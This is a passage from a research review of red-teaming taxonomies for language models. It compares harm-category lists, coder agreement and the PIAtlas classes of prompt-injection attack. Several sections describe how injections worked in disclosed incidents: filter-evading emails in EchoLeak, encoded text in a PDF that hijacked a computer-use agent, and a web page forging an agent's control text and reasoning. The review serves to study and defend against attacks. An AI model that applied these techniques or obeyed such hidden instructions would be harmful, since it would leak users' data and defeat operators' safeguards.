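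| Harm | Crowdworkers | Interviewees | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Discrimination and injustice | Reinforced bias; worse performance for some groups | Harassment/discrimination |
| Abusive language | Hate speech and offensive language; bullying and harassment | Toxic language; bullying on social media | Harassment/discrimination |
| Violence | Violence and incitement; terrorism and organized crime | Violent content; injury by a robot | Physical harm |
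| Sexual content | Sexual exploitation and human trafficking | Pornographic content | Sexual/adult content |
| Personal information | Attempts to obtain personal information | Leaks of information | Privacy |
| Falsehoods | Subtle requests for misinformation | Misinformation; invented text | Disinformation |
| Dishonesty and fraud | Non-violent unethical behaviour | Phone scams; tax evasion; cheating at homework | Fraud/deception; economic harm |
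| Self-harm | Self-harm | Suggestions of self-harm | No separate category |
| Hacking | No attacks involving code | Automated hacking | Malware/hacking |
| Animal abuse | Animal abuse | – | No separate category |
| Professional advice | – | – | Expert advice |
| Government decisions | – | – | Government decision-making |

Seven of the twelve harms appear in all three columns. This is some evidence that people with different backgrounds worry about similar things, since the crowdworkers and the interviewees chose their own topics. But the rows are broad. The sexual content row includes both human trafficking and pornography, which are very different harms. The falsehoods row includes both people who want to deceive others and people the model has misled.

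The lists also divide abuse differently. Ganguli and colleagues use separate tags for discrimination, hate speech and bullying, while JailbreakBench combines harassment with discrimination. The Singapore organizers divided bias by the kind of group it affects, so one prompt about poor women from a rural province could belong to three of their categories.

Some harms are probably missing from a study because of who took part in it. Crowdworkers with no programming background had little reason to ask for malicious code, whereas several of the interviewees worked in computer security. Ganguli and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier red-teaming exercise on DALL·E 2, an image generator. Specialists in that exercise had a category for copyright and trademarks, which was missing from the crowdworkers' attacks.

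### Company rules and reused datasets

When two lists of harm categories share distinctive entries, a common source is a more likely explanation than separate discovery. Expert advice and government decision-making, for example, are unusual things for an attacker to want, but they make sense as restrictions on how customers may use a product. Several benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, and the eight prohibited scenarios in Liu and colleagues' jailbreak study also came from such rules.

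Red-teaming papers often copy their risk categories from existing sources. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing risk taxonomy, 19 used none and only four proposed their own. Sources for the reused taxonomies included the usage policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and many earlier datasets, among them the crowdworkers' attacks from 2022. The researchers searched for papers that mentioned a framework, taxonomy or guideline, so reuse may be less common in red teaming generally than these figures suggest.

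Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, who described how datasets come to share harm categories. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused them. Those who reused data usually adopted its definitions of harm. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made it easier to compare results fairly. Those who created datasets typically picked categories from established taxonomies that suited their purpose.

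Software can pass on categories less visibly. One practitioner used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in a collection of conversations, then kept those whose replies Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled unsafe. If neither tool detected a certain harm, the filtering would remove examples of it before the practitioner could name it. A list of categories based on the remaining conversations could appear to come from the data but still reflect the two companies' definitions.

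Practitioners sometimes changed what they inherited. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because they did not fit his understanding of a copyright violation. Another prioritized illegal activities over fake news about celebrities, which he considered less severe. A third collected examples of stigmas from people and papers for a dataset, but kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These decisions make lists differ even though nobody had found a new kind of harm in the attacks.

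All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields specifically on red teaming. In the Singapore workshops, participants who knew the society in question raised caste, which suggests what such experts might add. Wan and Alvarado Garcia led both the interviews and the review of 76 papers, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence about reuse, although they draw on different material.

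It is sometimes reasonable for benchmarks to share rules about harm. A strategy category is largely a claim about how people attack models, and new attacks can show that it is wrong or incomplete. A harm category also involves a decision about what is unacceptable. A company has good reason to test whether its model breaks the company's own rules, and a benchmark based on those rules suits that purpose. But when several benchmarks are based on the same rules, their matching categories don't count as separate discoveries.

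### Attempts to measure the overlap

Categories drawn from the same source may not measure the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that all take their categories from usage policies. For each category in each benchmark, they ranked 13 open models by how unsafe their responses were. If "fraud" means the same thing in two benchmarks, their fraud rankings should be similar, or at least more similar to each other than a fraud ranking is to the privacy or hate rankings within the same benchmark.

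Benchmarks ranked the models similarly in only four of the ten categories. These included concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not privacy, political campaigning or hate. A shared category name is therefore poor evidence that two benchmarks would rank models similarly.

Different definitions are only one possible reason, since each benchmark also has its own prompts and its own scorer, usually a language model with instructions for judging responses. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer judged 97.4% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, compared with only about 12% for JailbreakBench's scorer on responses to those prompts. Across the study, changing the scorer generally altered the results more than changing the prompts did. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis of categories exploratory, and 13 models are not many for comparing rankings.

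Wan and colleagues give an example in which automated evaluators differed on both whether a response was harmful and what kind of harm it contained. A model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody rather than misinformation.

A missing category can also reduce the number of attacks detected. In the same study, a human annotator judged 48 of 1,040 responses to be successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no misinformation category, missed 35 of the 48, and 23 of those 35 were responses to requests for misinformation.

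In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the prompts in five open benchmarks rather than the headings. They used UMAP, as Ganguli and colleagues had done with their attacks, but drew the boundaries with an algorithm called k-means. This produced six groups of harms, which the benchmarks covered unevenly. GretelAI concentrated on privacy, while WildGuardMix had more about self-harm.

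The groups were distinct but not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.470. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. K-means also sorts every prompt into a preset number of groups, so the six groups are a reasonable summary of the prompts but not proof that there are six kinds of harm. Prompt lengths also differed between benchmarks, which Bennion and colleagues warn may have confounded the comparison.

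*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reports even less overlap in coverage. It compares HarmBench and two other evaluation frameworks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, against a matrix of attacks. No two frameworks covered the same cell, and together the three covered at most 25% of the matrix. However, the matrix sorts attacks by more than harm. One row is for service disruption, which is a kind of damage, but one column is for model internals, so two frameworks could test the same harm and still cover different cells.

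Categories can also overlap within one list. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) presents a dataset of questions and answers labelled with 19 harm categories. It reports a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, meaning that annotators who marked an answer for one often marked it for the other. Most other pairs had low or negative correlations. The paper also reports that annotators labelled some answers inconsistently and that finer categories were harder to keep separate.

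### Comparison with strategy lists

The crosswalks give limited support to the impression that harm lists are more alike than strategy lists. That impression arises because words such as "privacy", "violence" and "fraud" have a common meaning outside red teaming, while "virtualization" and "context switching" do not. If any overlap counts as a match, the interviewees' harms cover eight of JailbreakBench's ten categories, or seven if phone scams count only as fraud and not as economic harm.

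Under the same loose rule, HackAPrompt's list also covered 80% of the interview study's five strategy categories, though far fewer of its techniques. JailbreakBench's headings are about as broad as those five categories, so at a similar level of detail there is no clear difference between how well harm categories and strategy categories match. With so few entries, changing one match would move the harm figure by 10 percentage points and the strategy figure by 20.

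Harm lists would probably agree less if they were more detailed. At the Singapore workshops, experts from several countries prioritized geographical bias but described local stereotypes. South Korean experts mentioned a belief that people from Chungcheong are hard to read, while Vietnamese experts described northerners' reputation for stinginess. Both are examples of geographical bias, but neither would have an exact counterpart in the other country's list.

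The studies that took measurements cannot settle the comparison either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell correlated model rankings, and Bennion and colleagues grouped prompts by their text. Neither result can be compared with the adjusted Rand index that Damianakis and Psounis calculated for strategies.

In a fair test, separate teams would sort the same attacks using two harm lists and two strategy lists, all with similar numbers of categories. The crowdworkers' conversations are public and cover many harms, but would be less suitable for comparing strategies. Ganguli and colleagues found in their own informal tests that asking a model to play a malevolent character could work, but they report that such attacks are missing from the released data.

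## Whether recurring categories are robust

A researcher who calls a category robust may be making any of four claims. Each needs its own test, and a category can pass one test and fail another.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Other people would form the category | Give several teams the same attacks and no list, then compare the categories they come up with |
| Other people can apply it | Give several people the same attacks and the same definitions, then compare their labels |
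| It survives a change of data | Look for it in attacks from another source |
| It survives new models and attacks | Look for it again after models, defences and attackers' methods have changed |

Anyone could apply the category "attacks with an even number of words" without error, and it would turn up in every dataset in every year, but no team would propose it. Teams reading jailbreak forums in early 2023 would readily have formed the category "DAN prompts", but it might be missing from a collection made elsewhere or a few years later.

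### Forming the same categories

In the best-known experiment on this question, from sociology, Armstrong and colleagues asked six researchers to identify the themes in one focus group transcript (*The Place of Inter-Rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, 1997). The six agreed closely on the basic themes but "packaged" them differently. Had they been classifying attacks, they would have agreed more on which attacks to include than on how to group them.

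Lakens (2026), in *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research*, reports that Armstrong and colleagues took the differences between analysts as a sign of how subjective qualitative research is. Lakens disagrees, arguing that the analysts in the published examples differed mainly in how much detail they gave, which better instructions could have fixed. This reading is fair if the goal is only to learn which topics came up. It is less reassuring for red teaming, because how analysts group attacks determines which ones a benchmark counts together.

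Lakens also describes a 2025 study by Makel and colleagues, in which two teams separately analyzed the same written answers from education researchers about questionable research practices. The teams found largely the same themes, but Makel and colleagues limit their conclusion to teams "with similar positionality", meaning a similar background and standpoint. Corbin and Strauss attached much the same condition to grounded theory.

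In a larger experiment from computer security, *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) had 65 students and seven researchers, mostly in pairs, code material about online security advice. In the pairs that coded interviews, each person first coded two interviews alone, then merged codebooks with their partner, coded the rest and drew a mindmap of the main themes.

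Of the 16 mindmaps, all the researchers' and most of the students' covered the same three main concepts: whether advice is effective, whether it is realistic and why people trust it. But these concepts were in the research questions that everyone received at the start. The only other main concept, how people adopt advice, appeared in one mindmap, by two researchers from a different institution. Ortloff and colleagues also counted 27 lower-level concepts, few of which appeared in many mindmaps.

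Even members of the same group often started with different concepts. On average, only 28% of the concepts in a group's mindmap had appeared in more than one member's first codebook, and 35% had appeared in no member's. The 35% figure is partly due to the method, since the first codebooks covered only two of the interviews.

Other pairs coded short survey answers, each a single piece of advice. The 16 usable codebooks contained 71 distinct kinds of advice, 15 of which appeared in at least ten codebooks. The average codebook contained about 29 kinds. If the pairs had picked these at random from the 71, only about four kinds would have appeared in at least ten codebooks.

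Concrete advice recurred most. Five of the nine kinds of advice about security software appeared in at least ten codebooks, compared with three of the 28 kinds about "mindfulness", such as being suspicious of links. If the same pattern holds for red-team categories, separate teams should form a category for encoded text more reliably than one for persuasion, which has many overlapping forms.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treats agreement between coding teams as strong evidence. Three teams analyzed interviews under different protocols and reached similar themes. The paper reports no agreement coefficient, on the grounds that such figures are contested in this kind of research and of little use when protocols differ. The teams seem to have worked at least partly on different interviews, since the paper links themes to particular interviewers' sets. Agreement across different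 interviews is impressive, but when a theme appears in only one team's results, nobody can tell whether the other teams overlooked it or had no material on it.

The papers behind the red-team strategy lists do not report an experiment comparing categories that people drew up independently. Yu and colleagues came close, since three researchers each drew up their own categories before merging them, but the kappa they report measures agreement on the merged codebook. The three people who sorted prompts for Liu and colleagues all started from the same list.

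Jailbreak prompts probably fall somewhere between the survey answers and the interviews that Ortloff and colleagues used. A prompt is a separate text with a clear beginning and end, like a survey answer, but it can contain several ideas and leave room for interpretation, as an interview can.

### Grouping attacks without labels

Software can partly stand in for a second team. Damianakis and Psounis had a program cluster 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks without access to the templates' PIAtlas labels. They instructed an encoder to represent each template's "rhetorical strategy", rather than its topic or task, as a long list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorted these lists into 33 groups.

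They compared these groups with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how well an attack's group predicts its labels. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

| How the templates were grouped | AMI |
|---|---|
| Encoder instructed to represent rhetorical strategy | 0.51 |
| By the benchmark they came from | 0.40 |
| Same encoder, no instruction | 0.36 |
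| A different encoder, no instruction | 0.26 |

The best score is clearly above chance, but it was helped by an instruction that specified the property to sort by and by setting the number of groups to 33, the number of techniques in the labels. When another algorithm determined the number of groups itself from the same encoder's output, it formed only two, and the AMI fell to 0.09.

Sorting templates by benchmark scores 0.40 because each benchmark tends to reuse a few constructions. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the templates by putting 400 tool names into five fixed wordings. Without ASB, the instructed encoder averages 0.37, slightly above the 0.32 for sorting by benchmark.

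Recognizing the same construction in different authors' work is a harder test for the program. Damianakis and Psounis checked this on a map of the templates divided into ten groups.

| Pair of templates | Share of pairs in the same group |
|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 98% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 39% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.3% |
| Any two templates | 15% |

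Two templates with identical techniques almost never ended up in the same group if they came from different benchmarks. For example, plain commands with added emphasis dominate two of the ten groups, one from ASB and the other from the benchmarks TaskTracker and SEP. The 98% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the matching pairs are ASB templates that differ only in the name of a tool.

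Damianakis and Psounis blame the encoder, which also responds to vocabulary and grammar, and point out that their labels were stable when they repeated the labelling. Their explanation is plausible, because a person can recognize a plain command in two different styles. But stable labels show only that the definitions are usable. The program found little sign of structure shared across benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that another observer would arrive at the PIAtlas techniques.

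### Applying the same definitions

People can apply a category consistently even if few of them would have thought of it. According to Lakens, MacQueen and colleagues wrote in a 1998 guide to codebooks that researchers should not expect coders to see the same themes naturally, but that coders can learn to apply the same themes reliably by repeatedly testing and revising the definitions together.

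PIAtlas has the most detailed check of this kind among the red-team taxonomies. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack templates. The model had to quote the words that justified each label, and over 99.5% of the quotes appeared word for word in the template. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the templates using the same codebook, without seeing the model's labels or where the templates came from.

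| Comparison on 300 templates | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about classes (six per template) | 97.7%, kappa 0.95 |
| Templates with identical sets of classes | 87.3% |
| Templates with identical sets of techniques | 56% |

These figures are consistent with each other. A template has an identical set of classes only if all six decisions match. If each decision matches 97.7% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all six will match about 0.977⁶ ≈ 87% of the time. With 34 techniques to decide on, there are many more chances for a difference. The two sets of techniques usually overlapped heavily even when they were not identical, so 56% does not mean that the model was wrong about nearly half the attacks. It does mean that claims about a particular technique deserve more caution than claims about a class.

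The model also applied the obfuscation and social engineering classes somewhat more often than Damianakis, who wrote the codebook. It labeled 110 of the templates as obfuscation and 142 as social engineering, while Damianakis labeled 100 and 131.

None of this shows that other people would invent the same six classes. Damianakis had helped write the definitions, and both he and the model followed the same tests in the same order, with rules for doubtful cases. Neither could propose a new class. There was no second human annotator, so the kappa of 0.95 does not measure how well two people would agree. An outsider with only the codebook would be a better test, because the people who wrote it may know what they meant even where the wording is unclear.

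Agreement was often lower in studies with several human coders. In the experiment by Ortloff and colleagues, the median agreement score within groups was 0.70 for the survey answers and 0.41 for the interviews. A few groups agreed perfectly on their first two interviews because the partners had copied each other's marked passages into their final versions.

Discussion between coders can also raise a reliability score. Lakens cites a 2013 study by Campbell and colleagues in which coders of in-depth interviews reached 54% reliability on average with a detailed codebook, and 96% after they discussed their disagreements. Some of that discussion presumably corrected mistakes. But Halpin argues in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* that power dynamics and pressure to conform can also shape what a coding team agrees on. A junior coder, for example, may simply give way. The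 score from before the discussion is therefore the better guide to how clear the definitions are, while the later score may describe the quality of the final labels.

### A change of data

Damianakis and Psounis labelled two very different collections with the same classes. The first was the 4,663 templates from benchmarks, and the second was a random sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the email contest, where people could adjust their attacks to get past working defences.

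| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

All six classes appear in both collections, but most occur at very different rates. Correcting for the model's labelling errors lowers obfuscation in the contest to 63% and social engineering to 59%, but the pattern remains.

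Defences are a likely reason for the change. A filter that searches for suspicious plain text gives attackers a reason to disguise it or make it look official. But the two collections also differ in other ways. The contest was entirely about email, and the sample came from a part of the data that overrepresents attacks that got the assistant to send a message.

The benchmark figures also depend on a few large sources. ASB makes up over 40% of the templates and contains almost no obfuscation. Without it, obfuscation would appear in about 9% of the benchmark templates instead of 5%. Scenario framing depends even more on one source, because BrowseSafe, a benchmark for AI web browsers, supplies about 550 of the roughly 630 templates with that class. The drop from 14% to 4% is therefore largely a difference between the contest and BrowseSafe.

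Such shifts can decide which categories a small study finds. A team that read 30 randomly chosen benchmark templates would have about a 19% chance of missing obfuscation and about a 1% chance of missing scenario framing. With 30 templates from the contest, the team would almost certainly see obfuscation but have a 27% chance of missing scenario framing. The two samples could produce different lists of categories even if the same people made both lists.

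Researchers often test defences for AI agents on ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. None of these four benchmarks contains scenario framing, so a team that built its list of attack categories from them alone would have no reason to include role play.

The survival of all six classes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had to choose from a fixed list. This method could have shown that a class was absent from the contest, but not that a new class was needed. Instruction manipulation was also very unlikely to disappear, because PIAtlas assigns that class to any injection that fits no other.

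The frequencies also measure how often people tried an attack, not how often it worked. Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal. A category can be common because many people kept trying an attack that failed.

### New models and new attacks

Inie and colleagues expected specific techniques to go out of date sooner than strategies. They also thought their study would stay relevant because it describes "fundamental cognitive processes that underpin red teaming". On this view, the ways people think about getting around a rule change more slowly than models do.

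Context overflow fits the prediction well because it depended on a contest rule and a model with a small token limit. The prediction does not fit Base64 and ROT13. Interviewees described both encodings in 2022 and 2023, and the security company HiddenLayer used both in October 2024 in a PDF that hijacked an AI agent controlling a computer. How long a technique lasts seems to depend on what it exploits, since a small token limit can disappear with the next version but later models can still read encoded text.

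Damianakis and Psounis sorted that attack and twelve others, which researchers disclosed between August 2024 and April 2026, into the PIAtlas classes. Most of the attacks targeted agents or assistants that could read outside material and act on it.

| Class | Incidents out of 13 | Including documented variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 13 | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 5 | 6 |
| Social engineering | 2 | 2 |
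| Scenario framing | 2 | 2 |
| Output coercion | 2 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 1 | 2 |

The broad classes of attack stayed the same, but many of the details were new. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. The email's instructions addressed the human reader and never mentioned AI, so the injection filter missed them. In February 2026, HiddenLayer described a web page that imitated the internal control text of an agent called OpenClaw to forge both a user message and the agent's own reasoning. Both attacks fit PIAtlas's categories, but neither the interview list nor HackAPrompt's list includes a technique for forging a model's reasoning.

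Role play recurs in many of the early lists, but none of the thirteen attacks in the incidents gave the model a persona. Both cases of scenario framing were false claims that the agent was working in a safe or test environment. Role play was still among the most effective categories in the 2026 MLCommons tests of jailbreaks, so whether it has lasted depends on the kind of attack. A persona can help someone who types a jailbreak get the model to say something it would otherwise refuse, whereas an attacker who hides text in a web page wants an agent to act and may only need the text to look like part of the job.

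The thirteen incidents are a small sample of attacks that researchers chose to publish. PIAtlas was also likely to fit them, because its classes ignore how an attack is delivered. Attackers now hide instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools, in memory that carries over between sessions, and in messages from other agents. Damianakis and Psounis regard these as new channels for familiar constructions, which is consistent with their definitions, but a taxonomy based on delivery would have needed new categories for all three. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the delivery was the clever part of many of the incidents, so much of what changed between 2024 and 2026 is outside their classes.

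The argument from human thinking is also limited because programs now find injections by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. These injections need not follow strategies that would occur to people. PIAtlas classifies them by what the text looks like, and puts strings with no readable meaning under obfuscation. This keeps the list complete, but a single technique for meaningless strings could cover attacks that work for quite different reasons.

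Some early evidence suggests that the known classes still work on current models. Damianakis and Psounis used their taxonomy to guide a language model in rewriting AgentDojo's injections for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. They report that the share of tasks attacked successfully at least once "was high", but give no figure. They also had no comparison group without the taxonomy, so the result shows that familiar constructions can still succeed, but doesn't show that they account for all the attacks that would.

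### Blind spots that every list shares

A crosswalk between two lists can show that an attack is missing from one of them, but not that it is missing from both. Every measure of agreement has this limit, because they all start from entries somebody wrote down or attacks somebody collected.

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they have not seen, and it shows the problem clearly. Suppose two independent teams each find 20 kinds of attack, and 16 of these are on both lists. The estimated total is

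20 × 20 / 16 = 25.

Together the teams have found 24 kinds, so only about one seems to be missing. But if there were ten more kinds that neither team could have found, perhaps because those attacks unfold over several days and both teams collected single prompts, the two lists and their overlap would be the same. The estimate would still be 25, although the true number would be 35.

Adding more teams does not help if they all have the same limitation. Comparing only the 21 schemes without a category for structural spoofing would have shown perfect agreement in leaving it out, even though this class of attack is common in the email contest.

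Many teams would share the limitations of the public data. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions, probably the largest of its kind. English is overrepresented, and the attacks hidden in outside material disproportionately target email assistants. The corpus contains only text, so it leaves out images and sounds altered to mislead a model without readable words. Some of the largest collections are private, including the full logs of the Gandalf game, which contain over 40 million submissions.

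The people doing the sorting can also overlook the same things. In the security advice experiment, only the pair from another institution proposed a main concept not in the instructions. One pair is weak evidence about outsiders in general, but it is a reason to include some. A language model may be a poor substitute for outsiders, because it was probably trained on many of the published lists.

A missing category would be most likely to show up among the attacks that a study left unsorted, so these are an easy place to start looking. The topic model for Tensor Trust left more than half of the attacks unsorted, and the reviewers of Anthropic's early red-team conversations often used the tag "other". Researchers usually set such material aside before they compare lists of categories.

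Attacks by people no researcher recruited would also help. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. Several teams who had not read the existing lists could each sort a sample of these injections into their own categories. This would test whether others form the same categories and whether those categories hold for new data. Any injection that none of the teams could place might belong to a category missing from all the older lists.
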